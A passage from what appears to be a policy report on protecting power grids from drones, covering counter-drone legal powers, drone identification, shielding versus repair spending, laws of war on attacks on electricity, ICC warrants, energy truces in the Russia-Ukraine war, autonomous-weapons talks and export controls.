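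The Act did not give power companies the same authority. A company can watch for drones and call the police, but it needs legal advice even on detection, because equipment that reads the radio signals between a drone and its controller may fall under wiretapping law. Cameras raise few legal problems. The federal government has set aside $500 million in grants for state and local counter-drone work, with the first half going mainly to places that hosted football World Cup matches in 2026.

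It makes sense to limit who can bring down aircraft, because a falling drone can injure people, radio interference can affect other users, and a nervous guard might mistake a light aircraft for a drone. But police have to travel to the site, and a flight may last only minutes. One compromise would be to let trained staff at a few critical sites act under police supervision. So far, most governments have preferred to give more powers to public forces.

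Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to give the federal police explicit powers against drones. The government also proposed letting the armed forces use weapons against drones when the police ask for help, which is sensitive because the constitution restricts military action at home. In December 2025 the government opened a joint centre to coordinate the federal and state authorities involved.

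Since 2021, British police have been able to order a pilot to land a drone. In October 2025 the UK government promised the armed forces more power to deal with drones near military bases. Unmanned Airspace's *The need to protect UK energy infrastructure from rogue drones* summarises a Sky News investigation in which campaigners and members of parliament called for more investment in protecting energy sites. A director at the National Energy System Operator, the state-owned body that runs the British electricity system, said there was not thought to be a current threat from drones, but thought no-fly zones over critical energy sites would be a "good idea".

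No-fly zones are cheap and give police a clear offence to investigate. If hobbyists know they must stay away, a drone that appears is more likely to deserve a response. But the zones burden legitimate users, including power companies, which would need permits for the drones they use to inspect their lines.

The European Union sets common safety rules for drones, but its member states decide who may use force against them. The European Commission's action plan of February 2026 therefore concentrates on cooperation, for example in detecting drones and testing equipment. This leaves policing under national control, but a company with sites in several countries still has to follow several sets of rules.

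These powers are too new to judge by results. The best early measure would be how quickly police reach a site and identify the drone's operator. A count of drones brought down would be less useful, because it would rise if officers stopped more harmless flights.

### Drone identification and built-in flight limits

Remote identification, or Remote ID, works like an electronic number plate. The drone broadcasts an identifying number, its own position, and the position of either the pilot or the take-off point. The police can then match the number to a registered owner. The EU's requirement took effect in January 2024, the United States began enforcing its rule that March, and the UK began phasing in a requirement in January 2026.

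Remote ID, the signal a drone broadcasts to identify itself, mainly helps a grid operator sort out unexplained sightings, like those near American nuclear sites. If most harmless drones broadcast their identity, security staff can spend their time on those that don't. Remote ID is cheap for governments because manufacturers build it in and buyers pay for it. The main objection is privacy, since members of the public can also receive the broadcast and see where a pilot is standing.

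Geofencing, a limit built into a drone's software, uses a map to warn the pilot about a restricted area or to block the flight. EU rules require warnings on many consumer models. People disagree about whether manufacturers should also block flights. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, voluntarily did so in the United States for years. In January 2025 it switched to official airspace data and replaced the blocks with warnings, arguing that the operator should be responsible for the flight and that enforcement is the authorities' job.

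Supporters of automatic blocking point out one software update can reach millions of drones at almost no cost. Blocking also prevents mistakes by people who have never read the rules, and such mistakes probably account for many flights near power stations. Critics object to a private company deciding where people may fly. Firefighters, journalists and line inspectors have complained about blocks that delayed lawful work. American officials also distrust DJI because it is Chinese, which makes it an awkward partner in protecting American infrastructure.

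Both sides have a point, and a legal requirement would answer some of the objections. Governments could decide which areas to restrict, publish the data and quickly approve legitimate work, while manufacturers built the limits into their software. The company could then no longer choose the rules or drop them. The limits would still mainly reduce accidents and false alarms. There is no good evidence on whether they have prevented an attack on a power supply.

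### Shielding many sites or recovering faster

A government with a fixed budget has to choose between shielding more sites and repairing damage faster. Shielding protects only the sites that have it, while the government can send spare parts and crews wherever the damage is.

Suppose attacks on the sites to be shielded would cause a share *h* of all outage time, and shielding would prevent a share *e* of that time. Shielding would then reduce total outage time by *h* × *e*. If the same money spent on spares and crews would shorten every outage by a share *r*, shielding is the better choice only when *h* × *e* is greater than *r*.

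Suppose that shielding a site prevents 80% of its outage time, and that faster repair would shorten all outages by 40%. Shielding reduces total outage time more than faster repair does only if the shielded sites would otherwise account for more than half of it, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If planners guess badly and those sites would account for only 10%, shielding cuts the total by 8%, compared with 40% for faster repair.

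These numbers are invented, but they help explain why the answer differs between Ukraine and a country at peace. Russia attacks the same substations repeatedly, so Ukraine can predict fairly well where the next damage will be, and *h* can be high. In Germany or the United States, attacks are rare and the attackers' motives have varied widely, so the sites are much harder to predict. Faster repair also helps after storms, accidents and arson, which are much more common there than drone attacks.

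Shielding in peacetime is easiest to justify for equipment that takes years to replace. More crews cannot shorten a four-year wait for a transformer, so without a spare, *r* is close to zero. The choice is then between a shield and a spare, and the spare has the advantage of also covering failures from old age.

Shielding and faster repair also work well together. If shielding prevents 40% of the outage time and faster repair shortens the remaining outages by 40%, total outage time falls to 36% of what it was (0.6 × 0.6). A 2022 EU directive on critical infrastructure gave governments until July 2026 to identify their most important operators, which must then prepare both to prevent disruption and to recover from it.

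For most countries at peace, it makes sense to spend first on shared spares, trained crews and backup power for hospitals and water systems, and to shield only the few items that would take very long to replace. Specific intelligence about a planned attack, or a series of attacks on similar sites, would justify shielding more.

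## What the law forbids and what states have agreed

No treaty bans attacks on electricity grids outright. Under the laws of war, a strike on a power station can be lawful or a crime, depending mainly on what the station does for the enemy's forces and what civilians would lose. These laws apply only in armed conflict. When one person or a small group attacks a substation in a country at peace, as the Nashville plotter planned to do, ordinary criminal law applies.

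### The rules that cover power supplies

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most lawyers regard its basic targeting rules as customary law, which binds all states and also armed groups such as the RSF.

Article 52 forbids attacks on civilian objects and sets two tests for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a power station is normally civilian and usually becomes a military objective only because of how the enemy uses it or intends to use it.

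Even then, an attack may be unlawful. The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage. Under the precautions in Article 57, attackers must check what they are hitting, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one least dangerous to civilians. A drone's small warhead may spare neighbouring buildings, but it does not protect a hospital that loses power because of the strike.

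Article 56 gives extra protection to "dams, dykes and nuclear electrical generating stations", but not to coal or gas plants. An army may not attack a protected site, even if it is a military objective, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. There are narrow exceptions for sites that give "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations.

Substations that connect nuclear plants to the grid are a harder case. Lapatina (2025), in *Russia and Ukraine Pummel Each Other's Energy Infrastructure*, reports that a Russian attack on 30 October 2025 damaged several of them. Two nuclear plants each lost a power line, and a third had to reduce the output of two units. Article 56 also covers military objectives "in the vicinity" of a nuclear station, but a substation many kilometres away is probably not covered. An attacker would still have to weigh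 the risk to the reactors when judging proportionality.

Article 54 protects "objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population" from attacks meant to deny them to civilians. Its examples include crops and drinking water installations but not electricity. The list is open-ended, so some lawyers would add the power supply of a waterworks or, in a Ukrainian winter, a heating plant. Others reply that the drafters were concerned with starvation and thirst. The case for protection is much stronger for a power line that feeds only a waterworks than for a national transmission network.

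### When a grid serves both hospitals and an army

Nearly every national grid supplies both civilians and armed forces, so lawyers disagree about how easily part of it becomes a military objective.

On a broad reading, most large power stations are military objectives in wartime, because railways, communications and arms factories all need electricity. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal that settled claims from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, took roughly this view in 2005. It decided that an Eritrean power station bombed by Ethiopia was a military objective even though the station was still being tested. The American military's law of war manual goes further by including objects that help an enemy sustain its war effort. The United States and its allies acted on the broad reading when they bombed Iraq's grid in 1991, as did NATO when it attacked Serbia's in 1999.

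Supporters of a narrow reading point to the words "definite" and "in the circumstances ruling at the time". These words require an attacker to judge each site by what it supplies now, instead of treating the whole grid as one target. Military bases often have generators, so cutting their mains supply may achieve little. On this reading, making civilians miserable so that they press their government to surrender does not count as a military advantage.

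Suppose a substation supplies a shell factory, a hospital and 50,000 homes. If the factory has no other source of power and a strike on the substation would stop it for two weeks, the substation is probably a military objective on either reading, and the next question is whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the factory has its own generators, a strike would gain almost nothing, and on the narrow reading the substation remains civilian. If the attacker could hit the factory itself with less danger to civilians, Article 57 favours attacking the factory.

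Much then depends on which harms count. Many lawyers, including those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), count indirect effects that a commander could reasonably foresee, such as a failed water pump or a dialysis patient without treatment. Sceptics object that a commander cannot predict such chains of events precisely. That objection is less convincing now than it was in October 2022, because after four winters of published reports a Russian commander can hardly claim not to know what blackouts do to Ukrainian cities.

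The narrow reading fits the treaty's wording better, but the conduct of powerful states gives more support to the broad one. Even under the broad reading, each Russian strike would have to satisfy the proportionality rule.

### Russian and Ukrainian strikes under the same test

Some Russian strikes may have been lawful, since Ukraine has arms factories that use mains electricity. The campaign as a whole is much harder to defend. Russia has attacked power supplies all over the country and intensifies its attacks in winter. In August 2026 it threatened that Ukrainians would freeze, which describes harm to civilians as an aim. Russia has also called many of the attacks retaliation, but the Protocol prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukrainian strikes cannot make an unlawful target lawful. That objection is weaker against Iran's threat to black out the Gulf, because Iran has not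 ratified the Protocol and lawyers dispute whether the ban on such reprisals binds states that are not party to it.

Most of Ukraine's attacks on energy inside Russia have hit oil refineries, depots and export terminals. Fuelling an army is a clear military use, so many of these sites qualify as military objectives on either reading. The argument is weaker for export terminals because they mainly contribute money, and it depends on something like the American view. Lapatina thinks Ukraine also wants fuel shortages to make ordinary Russians feel the effects of the war. That effect alone is no more a military advantage than leaving flats in Kyiv cold, though a petrol shortage does much less harm than a lack of heat or water at −20°C.

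Ukraine has also attacked electricity facilities. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war* (2025) describes strikes on a few Russian thermal power plants that caused blackouts in front-line towns. The Crimean campaign of 2026 was far larger. Isolating Crimea, where many Russian troops are based, is a legitimate military aim, but the legal test applies to each of the 154 facilities that Ukraine claimed to have hit. If some of them supplied only homes and water pumps, their location in occupied territory would not make them lawful targets. There is too little public evidence about what each facility supplied to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

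### The International Criminal Court's warrants

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over attacks on Ukraine's electricity system. The first two, in March 2024, were for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. JURIST's *ICC issues arrest warrants for two Russian military commanders* (2024) reports that the court suspects them of ordering attacks on civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians. JURIST's *ICC issues arrest warrants for top Russia defense officials* (2024) reports that in June the court added Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. They face allegations of war crimes and crimes against humanity over the same strikes. According to the SSU, Ukraine's security service,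 Kobylash and Sokolov carried out Shoigu and Gerasimov's orders.

Gwara Media's *ICC issues arrest warrants for Russia's former defense minister Shoigu* reports that the judges found reasonable grounds to believe the strikes were directed against civilian objects. For any installations that might have been military objectives, they considered the expected civilian harm clearly excessive. They therefore did not have to settle the dispute over dual-use sites, and prosecutors could lose the argument over some sites and still win a conviction. But the judges were applying the "reasonable grounds" standard for a warrant and had not heard from the defence. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, including proof of what each commander knew and intended.

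None of the four is known to have been arrested. The ICC has no police and cannot hold a full trial without the accused, so the warrants "rely entirely on being carried out by states", according to Amnesty International UK's *Ukraine new ICC arrest warrants against Russia targeting electricity infrastructure*. Russia is not a member of the court and rejects its jurisdiction. For now the main practical effect is that the men risk arrest if they travel to a member state, though some members have ignored other warrants.

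The allegations cover missile strikes between 10 October 2022 and 9 March 2023, but not drones or the far heavier attacks since. Ukraine joined the court in January 2025, but declared that for seven years it would not accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Lawyers dispute whether the declaration has legal effect, because Ukraine had previously accepted the court's jurisdiction without that limit. If it does, a case over Crimea's blackouts would be much less likely.

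UN investigators have gone further than the court. In 2024, the UN's human rights monitors found reasonable grounds to believe that Russia's campaign had violated basic principles of the laws of war. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry said in 2023 that the attacks might amount to crimes against humanity, and by October 2026 it had concluded that they did. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population as part of a policy, so the commission could rely on the pattern of strikes as well as on individual cases. The commission cannot convict anyone and its findings are not binding, but prosecutors can use the testimony it collected.

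### Energy truces

Since March 2025 the United States has brokered or announced four halts to attacks on energy. None led to a lasting fall in attacks.

The first agreement had the clearest terms. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine agreed to stop striking energy infrastructure for 30 days, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. Russia published a list of protected sites, including power plants, substations, refineries and pipelines. The two sides disagreed about when the truce had started, each accused the other of breaking it, and no neutral body was monitoring compliance.

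The Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) provides a partial test of Russia's compliance. Russia launched 4,198 drones in March and 2,422 in April, a fall of 42%, but the number that hit a target barely changed, from 377 to 379. The institute warns that launches may have fallen because Russia ran down its stock of drones in March. The hits also include non-energy targets, so these figures cannot show whether Russia spared the grid. Ukrainian officials presented evidence that it did not, and Lapatina also concludes that Russia failed to comply.

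The second truce came during severe cold. On 29 January 2026 President Donald Trump said he had personally asked Putin for a pause. The truce's dates were unclear. Ukrinform's *Kremlin to present 'energy truce' as concession in future negotiations* cites Zelensky's account that it was supposed to run from the talks of 23 and 24 January until the next round. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), from the conflict monitor ACLED, found a lull in strikes on energy infrastructure from 30 January to 1 February. Russia then attacked with 450 drones and 71 missiles. *A sham energy truce* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the attack cut off heating to 1,170 buildings in Kyiv and 820 in Kharkiv at −25°C.

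Those three days may not have been a truce. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *'Energy truce' could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal* points out that Russia usually follows a mass attack with five or six days of lighter drone strikes, so a three-day gap between mass attacks would be normal. But ACLED found a pause in targeted strikes on power plants and substations, some of which would probably have continued in an ordinary lull. Russia may well have spared the grid briefly, but it hit railways instead, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW*. The grid also suffered a cascading blackout on 31 January without a direct strike, so such a short pause gave engineers little chance to recover.

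The two announcements in autumn 2026 had no published terms. AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026) reports that Trump claimed an agreement on 14 September, which came to nothing, and another on 11 October. Zelensky welcomed the second and said Ukraine would stop hitting Russian energy sites if Russia did the same. Russia struck a power plant in Kharkiv that evening.

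The weekly counts for that autumn are too inconsistent to measure any effect of the ceasefire effort. *Hours after Trump declared an energy ceasefire, Russia hit Kharkiv power plant* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Zelensky counted more than 200 strikes on the grid in the week to 11 October. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Answer to Trump’s Energy Ceasefire?* gives 76 attacks for another week during the effort. The energy minister counted only about 350 attacks in all of September and October, so Zelensky was probably counting individual hits and the others whole attacks. There is no sign of a lasting reduction, because attacks had become more frequent by late November.

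In *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?*, Atalan (2026) argues that a truce could hold if it had a short list of protected sites, independent satellite checks, and graduated responses, so that a single violation did not end it. These terms would address the disputes of 2025 but would not give Russia a reason to sign, since attacks on the grid hurt Ukraine most in winter. Chatham House argued in November 2025 that heavier Ukrainian strikes on refineries would supply that reason. Ukraine kept up its strikes, and a year later the best result was a three-day pause.

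### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems agreed on the elements of a possible new instrument. These elements include a definition, bans on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, a requirement for human judgement and control, and rules on testing and accountability.

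The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with them. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. In September, Russia had told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

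Even a binding treaty might do little to protect power grids. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, analyses the agreed definition. The definition covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair interpreted this to mean that a weapon is not autonomous if the people planning an attack have chosen the particular targets, but that the definition applies if they choose only a class of targets and the system picks from it.

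| Drone | Who chooses the target | Likely to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early Geran on a pre-set route | Crew, before launch | No |
| Geran steered by radio link | Operator, in flight | No |
| FPV drone with target-following | Operator, in flight | No |
| V2U, if reports about it are right | Software | Yes |

Most of the drones that have damaged power supplies belong in the first two rows. The boundary is uncertain because the definition depends on what a system can do, so a drone able to choose its own targets might meet it even if its crew had sent it to a fixed point. EJIL: Talk! also notes that the final wording dropped a condition in the CCW GGE on LAWS's earlier *Rolling Text* (2025) that the parts of a weapon be "functionally integrated". Separate sensors and computers that merely work together with a weapon may now fall within the definition.

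Earlier drafts would have allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A power station is almost never military by nature, so the rule would have banned autonomous attacks on nearly all of them, whatever they supplied. The summer 2026 draft left the rule out, and in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) the ICRC asked states to restore it. States probably did not, since Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were missing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, in which states could bring the rule back.

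The ICRC warns that armed groups could acquire autonomous weapons designed to attack people. The CCW can legally bind such groups during a civil war in a country that has accepted its extended scope, but they take no part in the talks and few would submit to inspections. The convention does not apply to isolated acts of violence in peacetime. A treaty that stopped states from making or supplying autonomous weapons could still reduce what armed groups obtain.

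### Export controls on drone parts

Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, or ban sales to certain countries. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, covers drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres. Its strictest rules apply only to those that can also carry at least 500 kilograms, ten times the weight of a Shahed-type drone's warhead. Most FPV drones cannot fly far enough to be covered. Iran never joined, so the regime did not stop it from supplying drones to Russia.

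Since 2022 Western governments have concentrated on keeping parts from Russia's arms industry. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan keep a common list of the goods it needs most, including chips and navigation equipment. The EU also requires exporters of sensitive goods to prohibit their customers from reselling those goods to Russia.

These controls have not stopped production. Russia's monthly drone launches have grown from hundreds to thousands since 2022, and investigators still find American electronics in the wreckage. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods on the common list were only about 10% below pre-sanctions levels. Much of the trade had moved to intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE.

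The controls have probably made parts more expensive. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. If a $35,000 drone had contained $7,000 of electronics, an 87% increase in their price would add about $6,100, or 17%, to the cost of the drone. That adds up across thousands of drones a month, but it is too small an increase to make Russia give them up. Nobody knows how many drones Russia would have built without the controls, so the launch figures alone do not prove that the controls failed.

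Controls on complete drones have a better chance of working, because there are fewer suppliers and the goods are harder to disguise, but they still depend on the supplier's government. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2004, but did not extend it to the rest of the country for two decades, and the Council's experts repeatedly reported violations. Export controls are least effective against a small group in a rich country at peace, because the group could buy a consumer drone without importing anything.
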